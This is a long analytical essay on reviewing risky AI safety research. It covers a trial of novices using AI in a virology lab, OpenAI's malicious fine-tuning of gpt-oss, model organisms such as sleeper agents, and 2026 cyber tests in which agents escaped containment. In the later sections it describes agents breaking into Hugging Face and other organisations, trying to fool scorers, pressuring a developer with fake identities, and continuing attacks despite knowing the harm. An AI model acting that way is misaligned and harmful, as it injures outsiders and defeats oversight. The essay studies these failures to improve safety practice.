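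The age of the models also limits the result. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The result also doesn't show what a model could do if someone trained it specifically to be dangerous. A company that wants to rely on a trial like this for a new model needs evidence that the new model is no more helpful than the models tested.

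### What an ethics board may not consider

Advarra, a commercial institutional review board, approved Active Site's plan. These boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. The participants gave written consent and could leave without penalty.

Before approving a study under the federal rules, a board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants, according to eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits for the participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, according to the rule as reproduced by Heidelberg University. But under the same paragraph, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained".

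The knowledge can therefore count in favour of a study but not against it. Suppose the trial had found that AI raised the success rate from 7% to 40%, and had shown which ways of using it worked best. Both governments and anyone planning an attack would have wanted to know this. The board could have counted the value to governments as a benefit, but under the rule it was not supposed to consider the value to attackers.

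One reason for this limit is that a board that could consider every later use of a finding might block a study because its members disliked the policies the finding could support. Board members who know how to protect volunteers may also know little about terrorism. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, describes long-range effects as speculative and dependent on many other events.

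SACHRP does want boards to protect people outside a study from more direct harm, even though the rules don't clearly require it. For example, a board should consider whether a participant in an infectious disease study might infect a family member. By this standard, Active Site's board should have considered whether someone could carry an infection home from the laboratory. It probably still wouldn't have been responsible for considering whether someone might use the published results to plan an attack, because that harm would depend on a chain of later decisions by other people.

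The federal rule may not have applied to the trial. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) refers to research that a federal agency conducts or supports, and the trial's named funders were all private. Active Site sought approval anyway, but a less careful group might not.

Other reviewers covered some of what the ethics board left out. Hong and colleagues thank an institutional biosafety committee, which focuses on containment. P3CO, the federal review that weighed risks to society, didn't apply because it covered only enhanced pathogens and the trial used none. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security came closest to judging the wider danger. It advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The paper doesn't mention the board having any power to stop the trial from starting.

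Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models and so had an interest in a reassuring result. Active Site limited their influence by registering its plan in advance and by concealing each participant's group from those who assessed and analysed the results. The funders also had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial. But an outside body would have been a better judge of whether to publish, especially if the result had been alarming.

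A reviewer concerned with society as a whole would also have asked who was being trained. The published entry requirements cover age, English, availability and laboratory experience, but do not list a background check. The added risk in this trial was probably very small, because universities teach the same skills to thousands of students and the participants never practised the whole process. A test of the whole process would need stricter screening, because a participant who succeeded would have learned how to make a virus.

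## Making a model more dangerous on purpose

The novices in the Active Site trial used AI models that companies had built for ordinary customers. But an attacker who has a model's weights can train it for the attack. In 2025 OpenAI did this to one of its own models to find out how dangerous it could become before letting anyone download it. Other researchers train models to lie or cheat so they can study how such faults arise and whether anything removes them. Either kind of experiment can produce a model more dangerous than the original, so someone has to decide whether to make it and what to do with it afterwards.

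### What an attacker could make of gpt-oss

OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or cut off a customer when it discovers misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could do neither once the weights were public.

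Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. People had already published "uncensored" versions of several open models. The OpenAI team therefore did the attacker's retraining itself, a method it called malicious fine-tuning.

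The team imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version further on biology and web research, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

The hacking version could run commands inside a container and browse the web. To prevent cheating, the team blocked websites that gave away the answers, but this would not have stopped a model from attacking other sites. In 2025 the model's weak hacking skills made such an attack unlikely. Anyone repeating the study with a much stronger model would need a barrier that prevents these attacks.

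### Below the danger threshold

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats. The company had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

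| Biology test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
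| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The retrained model could recall a lot of information but was poor at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge but lower on their other biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests, and the two models did about equally well on them.

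The extra training barely helped with hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. The model would have needed an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be workable for someone searching published code for flaws, but on a live system so many attempts would probably expose the attacker.

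OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The company released the model in August 2025 and said the results had contributed to its decision. The Active Site trial, which ran that summer, gives the group's conclusion some support, because the AI models of the time did not measurably help novices finish the core laboratory tasks.

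The "worst case" in the paper's title is too strong, though, because the team had little training data, used simple tools, and didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. OpenAI had also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut. This suggests that more biology data might not help an attacker much, and that withholding only some of the data may do very little to make a model safe.

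The comparison with other open models has the opposite weakness. The team didn't retrain those models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already make and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained gpt-oss beat by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI then relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. The same model would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, since a series of small steps could bring open models to High.

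The experiment's own risk depended on its result. If the result was reassuring, OpenAI would release gpt-oss and attackers could retrain it themselves, so OpenAI's retrained copy added little danger. If the result was alarming, OpenAI would presumably have kept gpt-oss private and held the only dangerous version. An alarming result would therefore have made the experiment both most useful and most dangerous, and a reviewer deciding on security beforehand should have planned for one.

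### What the outside reviewers judged

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI trained the model further to find mistakes in lab procedures, described the assumed attacker more clearly and reported how much the refusals had affected the scores. It also reran ProtocolQA, because an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance.

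METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, mattered most, and METR considered it only partly addressed. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend on that one test. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. People outside the company therefore can't check whether OpenAI decided in advance what result would stop the release.

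The reviewers judged whether the method was sound. OpenAI's guidelines restricted them to recommendations that would improve the elicitation or the tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by the company within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider an attacker with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the result.

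These guidelines left out the danger of doing the experiment. By the time the reviewers saw the draft, OpenAI had already given o4-mini the same malicious training. That may have been the riskier step, because no outsider could have made the same model without o4-mini's weights, which OpenAI had not published and did not plan to publish.

Reviewers who check only the method are also likely to make an experiment more dangerous. Seven of METR's recommendations were about getting more capability out of the model. This was good advice for making an accurate estimate, but someone else then has to decide how far to go. The American officials who reviewed the bird flu projects had that job, and they could ask for changes that made the experiments safer.

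METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to how the published paper's treatment of thresholds differed from an earlier draft's. METR says that it complied and that its conclusions stayed the same.

### Planting faults in weak models

OpenAI had to experiment on gpt-oss because it wanted to know about that particular model. Researchers who want to know how deception arises, or whether a detector can find it, can use any model that deceives. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares this work to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the laboratory and try to understand it. AI researchers call a model made this way a "model organism", after the animals that biologists use.

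Researchers plant a fault in a model mainly so that they know it is there. If a model learned by itself to deceive well, it would pass the tests meant to catch it, so nobody could use it to measure how good those tests were. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) similarly justifies inducing faults on the grounds that, with natural ones, researchers often don't know the right answer and can't easily rule out other explanations.

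*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them. They label its conversations as training and reward it only for answers that look helpful, harmless and honest. Then they change the label to deployment and see whether the model goes back to its original instruction. The model can also write private notes that the training process doesn't score, so the researchers can read its reasoning. The insult is a harmless stand-in for a serious betrayal, much as Active Site's virus was a stand-in for a dangerous one.

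"Sleeper Agents", an early paper discussed in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), planted deceptive behaviour in this way and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove it. The result was useful even though the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, because developers might otherwise have assumed that standard training would fix the problem.

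Weak models make the work safer. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it planned to train harmful traits into small models that were "not capable enough to be dangerous". It said the same research on larger models carried obvious risks, and that it did not plan to do it on models capable of serious harm. Some faults can appear in very weak models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on narrowly harmful examples can make even a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) misbehave much more broadly. The largest gpt-oss model has more than 200 times as many parameters.

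### Whether the results carry over

The 2023 proposal includes an objection to its own plan: a planted fault may work differently from one that arises by itself. For example, a fix may work on a model that researchers prompted to pursue a hidden goal but fail on one that acquired the goal during its original training. To address this, researchers would plant the same fault in several ways and look for explanations that hold for all of them. They would also measure how the fault changes as models grow, and do less to induce it each time, until they find out whether it appears in ordinary training.

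Later evidence supports both the objection and the reply. *How to train your model organism* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that results from studying the inner workings of these models depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. A detector that works on one planted fault may therefore have learned to recognise signs of the planting rather than the fault itself. But in November 2025 Anthropic reported that an experimental model trained in real coding environments used to develop Claude began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to (IBTimes UK, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). So at least some of the faults that researchers have planted can also arise without being planted.

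An experiment is more convincing when it closely resembles the development of a real product, but a closer resemblance requires a more capable model. The 2023 proposal argued that its experiments were safe because the best models of the day still failed ARC's tests of autonomous replication, and the researchers would only fine-tune existing models and would not release the results. It also called for having the experiments ready to rerun on each new generation. Every rerun brings the research closer to the models that Anthropic had said it would not use in such experiments, and Anthropic's statement doesn't define "serious harm" or name a test that would show when a model had become capable of it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, as SiliconANGLE reported, so the argument that models are too weak to be dangerous no longer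 works for its strongest ones.

Researchers can still study a strong model if they choose a harmless fault, such as the insult, but they have to be confident that the training won't cause worse behaviour elsewhere. The broad effects of narrow training give them reason to doubt this. They can also avoid retraining altogether. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes making frontier models misbehave by giving them a harmful goal in their instructions. This leaves no altered weights for anyone to steal, though the agents still need containment during the session. It also shows only what a model might do with such a goal, and gives little evidence about whether ordinary training would ever produce one.

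### Keeping an unprotected version

Bowen and colleagues argue for testing models both with and without safeguards, which requires someone to have an unprotected model. They accept that thieves and insiders may target these models, especially at organisations that handle several versions or keep unprotected weights for research. A company that builds one only for the test, outside its usual training process, may take on a further security risk. Bowen and colleagues recommend strong security and restricted access, which is reasonable, but the benefit of testing then depends on how well the company provides them.

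Sometimes evaluators can get most of the information without an unprotected version of the model. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) had no access to unprotected versions of the four commercial models they studied, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned some of the questions into openly dangerous requests to see whether the models would refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on the chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Only 39 dangerous requests passed the filter for this test, and Bowen and colleagues say the limits they used to sort the models into safe and unsafe were arbitrary. Still, the method distinguished GPT-4o, which mainly needed better safeguards, from o1,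 whose weights mainly needed guarding.

Mild questions give only a lower limit on what a model could do for an attacker. They can't show how well it would help over a long conversation about a weapon. It would be sensible to ask the mild questions first and remove the safeguards only if the answers don't settle whether to release the model. In the gpt-oss study, the model refused many questions in only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, so the company could have run most of the others on the ordinary model. Removing the refusals was necessary for that one test and for measuring what further training could add.

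Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to test unprotected models. A company can give an institute remote access, which lets it query the model without holding a copy. The institute would need the weights only for work such as its own fine-tuning.

Remote access needs guarding too, because a company's control over access to a model can fail without the weights leaving the company. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic's report found the screening at many of the vendors inadequate. A setting meant for internal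 use had switched off the filters. It had also switched off logging, so any misuse would have been harder to discover. The models' trained refusals were a separate protection, so the models would not necessarily have answered every request.

OpenAI has said less about its retrained models. Wallace and colleagues say they are not releasing the weights, but they don't say who may use them or how long the company will keep them. There are good reasons to keep such a model for a while, since reviewers may ask for another test, as they did here, and a later team may want to try a new defence on it. But the risk of theft grows with time and with the number of copies. If thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing any given copy, a laboratory that keeps one copy for six months has about a 0.5% chance of losing it. A laboratory that keeps three copies in separate places for five years has about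 a 14% chance of losing at least one.

The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. The retrained gpt-oss became less valuable to thieves once anyone could download the original, but outsiders still could not make the retrained o4-mini. The retrained o4-mini also loses its value to thieves as open models improve, so most of the danger comes in the first months, when it is also most useful to researchers. A weak model may pose negligible danger from the start. The 2023 proposal assumed that researchers would keep their faulty models private, but Anthropic has since announced an open-source replication of one of its faulty models, which lets others practise finding the fault.

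A laboratory could set a deletion date before training begins, name the people who may use the model until then, and require a written reason for any extension. Deletion protects less if the training data and code remain, because someone could use them to recreate the model. But a thief would also need the original weights and enough money for the training. A laboratory that may want to repeat the study can therefore delete the retrained weights and keep the data and code under guard, if it is willing to pay for the training again.

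## Cyber tests that reached real people and companies in 2026

A cyber test can do harm while it is running, because the evaluators give a model tools and something to attack, whereas an attacker has to steal a retrained model before doing any harm with it. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real people and organisations. In all three cases, the evaluators had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. They had different reasons for thinking that outsiders were safe, all of which turned out to be wrong.

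### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

OpenAI's ExploitGym test measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In the summer of 2026, the company ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a highly capable research model that it never meant to release. It turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, and relied on a test environment that it thought was sealed off from the internet. The environment wasn't sealed off, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to discover this.

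In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, and some of the agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on until the shared service broke down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet by another route.

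From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords and other credentials for its working systems, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a few accounts on other services. Hugging Face's analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

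OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its tests on 20 July, after another internal alert, and told the public a day later.

The advice of 27 June was harder to get right at the time than it seems in hindsight. ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, so an alert about suspicious behaviour may have looked like a sign that the test was working. But stopping would have cost far less than a break-in could. Suppose a day's pause costs $50,000 in lost computing and staff time, and a break-in at another company costs $5 million. The pause is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the break-in. Staff had just found agents misusing an internal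 service, so they could hardly have been sure that the chance was lower.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of the system meant to contain them. The repairs closed the routes engineers had found but did not address the agents' ability to find new ones, which the company had just seen. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although the responders had seen it on 27 June. Anyone who approves a restart needs to know everything the agents did, including behaviour that seemed harmless at the time.

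OpenAI now has software that monitors the models' written reasoning and actions and pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

This rule is better than leaving the decision to whoever is on call, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The alert of 27 June was accurate, so nobody could have shown that it was false. But in a hacking test, staff may class an accurate alert as "expected behaviour" and let the run continue. To prevent this, the evaluators need a stopping rule that covers contact with any system the test doesn't permit. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the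 break-in. That's useful, but the company had an alert two weeks before it and didn't act.

In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the commentator thezvi complains that OpenAI ran the test without meaningful supervision and after repeated warnings. The complaint about warnings is fair. There was some supervision, since the tools raised alerts and people investigated them, but it did not affect whether the test continued.

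### Anthropic's unchecked assumption

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked it. Trying to reach an outside website from inside each environment before the first run would probably have exposed the mistake.

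Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, as soon as it saw records suggesting a model might have been online. It identified the three incidents the next day. The company was right to stop the evaluations before confirming what had happened. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

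In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records from a much wider range of tests and training. It used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Runs | Harm to outsiders |
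|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

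The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had not been watching the tests as they ran, and nobody had read the records closely afterwards. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI disclosed in early August that the same contractor, Irregular, had made the same mistake with some OpenAI models, which then hacked a real target. When several companies share a contractor, one wrong setting can endanger outsiders through all of them, so each company needs to check the setting itself.

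Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models had behaved this way. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The models had written that they were in a simulation, as their instructions told them, and Anthropic largely took these statements as sincere. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic was blaming both its security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions.

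Its September analysis gives the evidence for this. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from several points and edited what the model saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm but mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran that incident, the model usually continued.

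The correction matters for how evaluators respond, because closing the open connection would have been enough only if it had been the only fault. Models that disregard signs of real harm are dangerous whenever a test environment's isolation fails for any other reason. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and outside partners must meet set requirements before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

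### AISI's decision to allow internet access

AISI's evaluators deliberately gave the agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models tested took no such actions in 44 runs.

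In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code. A member of the public examined the code safely and recognised the danger, and the developer refused it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent kept trying until it reached the run's text limit. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

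AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. This response was much faster than either company's, but the agents had already been active for three days. The team found them through its general network monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models because it wanted the tests to resemble a real attack and the agents to be able to download the tools they needed. It did not expect the agents to use the connection against people, and it concedes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as the models improved. The evaluators could have downloaded a fixed set of tools for the agents beforehand, although this would have been less realistic. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

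The purpose of the test makes the decision look worse. AISI was comparing how models performed on a new simulated network and an existing one. Such comparisons are worthwhile, because a poorly designed test gives misleading results, but this one probably didn't need the most capable models, with their filters off, on the open internet. The evaluators could have tried the new network on weaker models first.

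AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had tightened control over internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluation work. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test instead of getting it by default. This will help only if someone is willing to refuse weak justifications, such as saying only that real attackers have internet access, which is true of every cyber test.

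### Three different mistakes about the same risk

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why outsiders seemed safe | The environment was supposed to be isolated | The contractor's environment was supposed to be offline | Evaluators had accepted the risk for earlier models |
| The mistake | Overrated its containment | Did not check an assumption | Relied on an outdated judgement |
| How the incident came to light | Hugging Face detected the break-in | Anthropic reviewed old records | AISI noticed unusual traffic |
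| Time from first harmful action to discovery | About 9 days | Up to 7 months | 3 days |
| Main change | Pause unless staff can dismiss an alert in 30 minutes | Stricter requirements for contractors | Case-by-case justification of internet access |

The chance that a run harms an outsider is roughly the product of three probabilities:

chance of harm = chance that the agent reaches outsiders × chance that it then acts against them × chance that nobody stops it in time

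OpenAI thought the first probability was very small, and Anthropic thought it was zero. AISI had deliberately made it 100%, so its judgement depended on the agents' good behaviour. All three had little protection from the last factor, because nobody was watching closely enough to step in.

A more capable model can raise all three probabilities at once. It is better at finding a way out, more persistent at difficult tasks, and possibly better at misleading whoever is watching. Suppose a weak model has a 1% chance of escaping, a 1% chance of then attacking someone, and a 50% chance of doing so before anyone stops it. The overall chance of harm is 1 in 20,000 per run. If a stronger model has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of then attacking, the overall chance is 1 in 200, a hundred times higher, even if monitoring works just as well. An evaluator who expects the risk to rise in proportion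 to one ability will underestimate it.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors suggest that monitoring may not work as well. It had built software that checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage or recklessness after a run. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

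AISI relied on the models choosing not to attack people, and later experiments show how unsafe that was. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. Wijk and colleagues found that agents at OpenAI also joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

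Newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulation of a flawed capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, as XenoSpectrum reports. Until someone settles this, it would be rash to relax containment because a model misbehaves less in tests. Even if the 30% figure is accurate, it is far too high for an agent that can reach real people.

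Clearer instructions are an easy partial remedy. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents identified which systems were part of the exercise, and AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software its ordinary customers use could reduce the models' tendency to break into its systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Evaluators who need to remove a model's refusals can still tell it to attack only the intended target, which shouldn't stop them from measuring how well it can do so.

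But telling an agent that a target is off limits is less reliable than blocking its access. In ten of AISI's Mythos 5 runs, the evaluators had mistakenly put the only intended route to the solution off limits. The agent tried to attack that route anyway in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum.

Faulty tasks were a factor at all three organisations. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and some of Anthropic's agents couldn't reach their simulated targets and went looking for real ones. Such faults raise the danger and also ruin the measurement, because an agent that can't succeed can't show how well it would have done on a working task. Evaluators should therefore solve each task themselves by the intended route before giving it to an agent, and end the run if the target becomes unreachable. AISI is adding checks of this kind, but they don't remove the danger completely, since some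 of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### When to repeat a risk judgement

AISI's earlier judgement may have been right at the time. An agent that gives up after a few failed attempts is unlikely to spend days deceiving a stranger, and open internet access makes the test more realistic. The judgement stopped being valid when the models changed, but AISI's procedures didn't require anyone to review it.

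The simplest remedy is to approve a test for named models only, so that evaluators need new approval to add a stronger one. AISI's test shows why this is necessary. AISI tested seven models under the same conditions, and one of them caused nearly all the trouble. A reviewer who had considered Mythos 5 separately might still have allowed it internet access, but would have had to ask what it could do with that access that older models could not.

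Evaluators can't fully answer this question before testing the model, but a first test offline can show how persistent the model is, whether it respects the limits of the task and whether it tries to escape. If it does poorly on any of these, they have learned something important without putting anyone at risk. If it does well, they can consider a limited connection. That connection should still have barriers and live monitoring, since the model may have behaved well offline because it recognised the test.

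Longer runs and unexplained alerts can also make an old estimate wrong, even if the model stays the same. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An assessment of what an agent might do in 20 minutes is of little use for predicting what it might do in a run that long.

An accident at another organisation is also a reason to reconsider a test. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before agents in AISI's test began targeting people. The announcement showed that agents looking for a solution to a test would attack real organisations, and AISI's agents already had the internet access that OpenAI's agents had to escape to get.

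A faster warning from Anthropic might have helped more. By 24 July, the company knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while its safeguards were off. AISI was testing the same model without its cyber filters, and the first harmful actions in those tests came the next day. Anthropic told the public on 30 July. It had good reasons to confirm the facts and contact the affected organisations before publishing details. But it could have immediately and privately told every outside evaluator to disconnect Mythos 5 from the internet, which would have revealed almost nothing sensitive.

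AISI's experience suggests that skipping repeated reviews can take more time than doing them. Its pause lasted about two months, and several of its teams had to work on security during that time. A short review before each new model would have taken far less time, even if it had sometimes delayed a test by a few days. A slow review, however, can leave a dangerous model untested just before its release.

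### What outside investigators have examined

Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the OpenAI incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say that their report notes every redaction important to their conclusions.

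They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not cover how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, what it planned to change, or the earlier incidents during training. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before it came out. Their work is therefore good independent evidence of the attack's size and why agents joined it, but outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

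METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its own incident and was still working out the scope.

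These investigations are separate from METR's October review of Anthropic's wider assessment of the risks from its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on a document Anthropic wrote, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. It can't replace an investigation based on the original records.

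METR runs similar tests, so it has some interest in how harshly people judge evaluators. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Because METR is investigating or due to investigate all three organisations, it would be useful for somebody else to check METR's records.

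### Outsiders who never agreed to take part

AISI called what happened "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and argued that evaluators need to find such behaviour before companies widely deploy more capable systems. This is the best argument for risky testing in general. AISI had never seen an agent try to deceive real people without being specifically prompted to, and its report helped other evaluators see what their own agents might do. Obsolete criticised the institute for losing control of the agents but called its disclosure "admirably thorough".

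But AISI designed the test to compare two simulated networks, and nobody planning it could have counted this discovery as an expected benefit. If evaluators could justify an accident by what they learned from it, they could justify almost any accident, including the escape of a virus from a laboratory. A reviewer has to judge a test by what people could have expected beforehand to learn from it and the harm they could have expected it to do.

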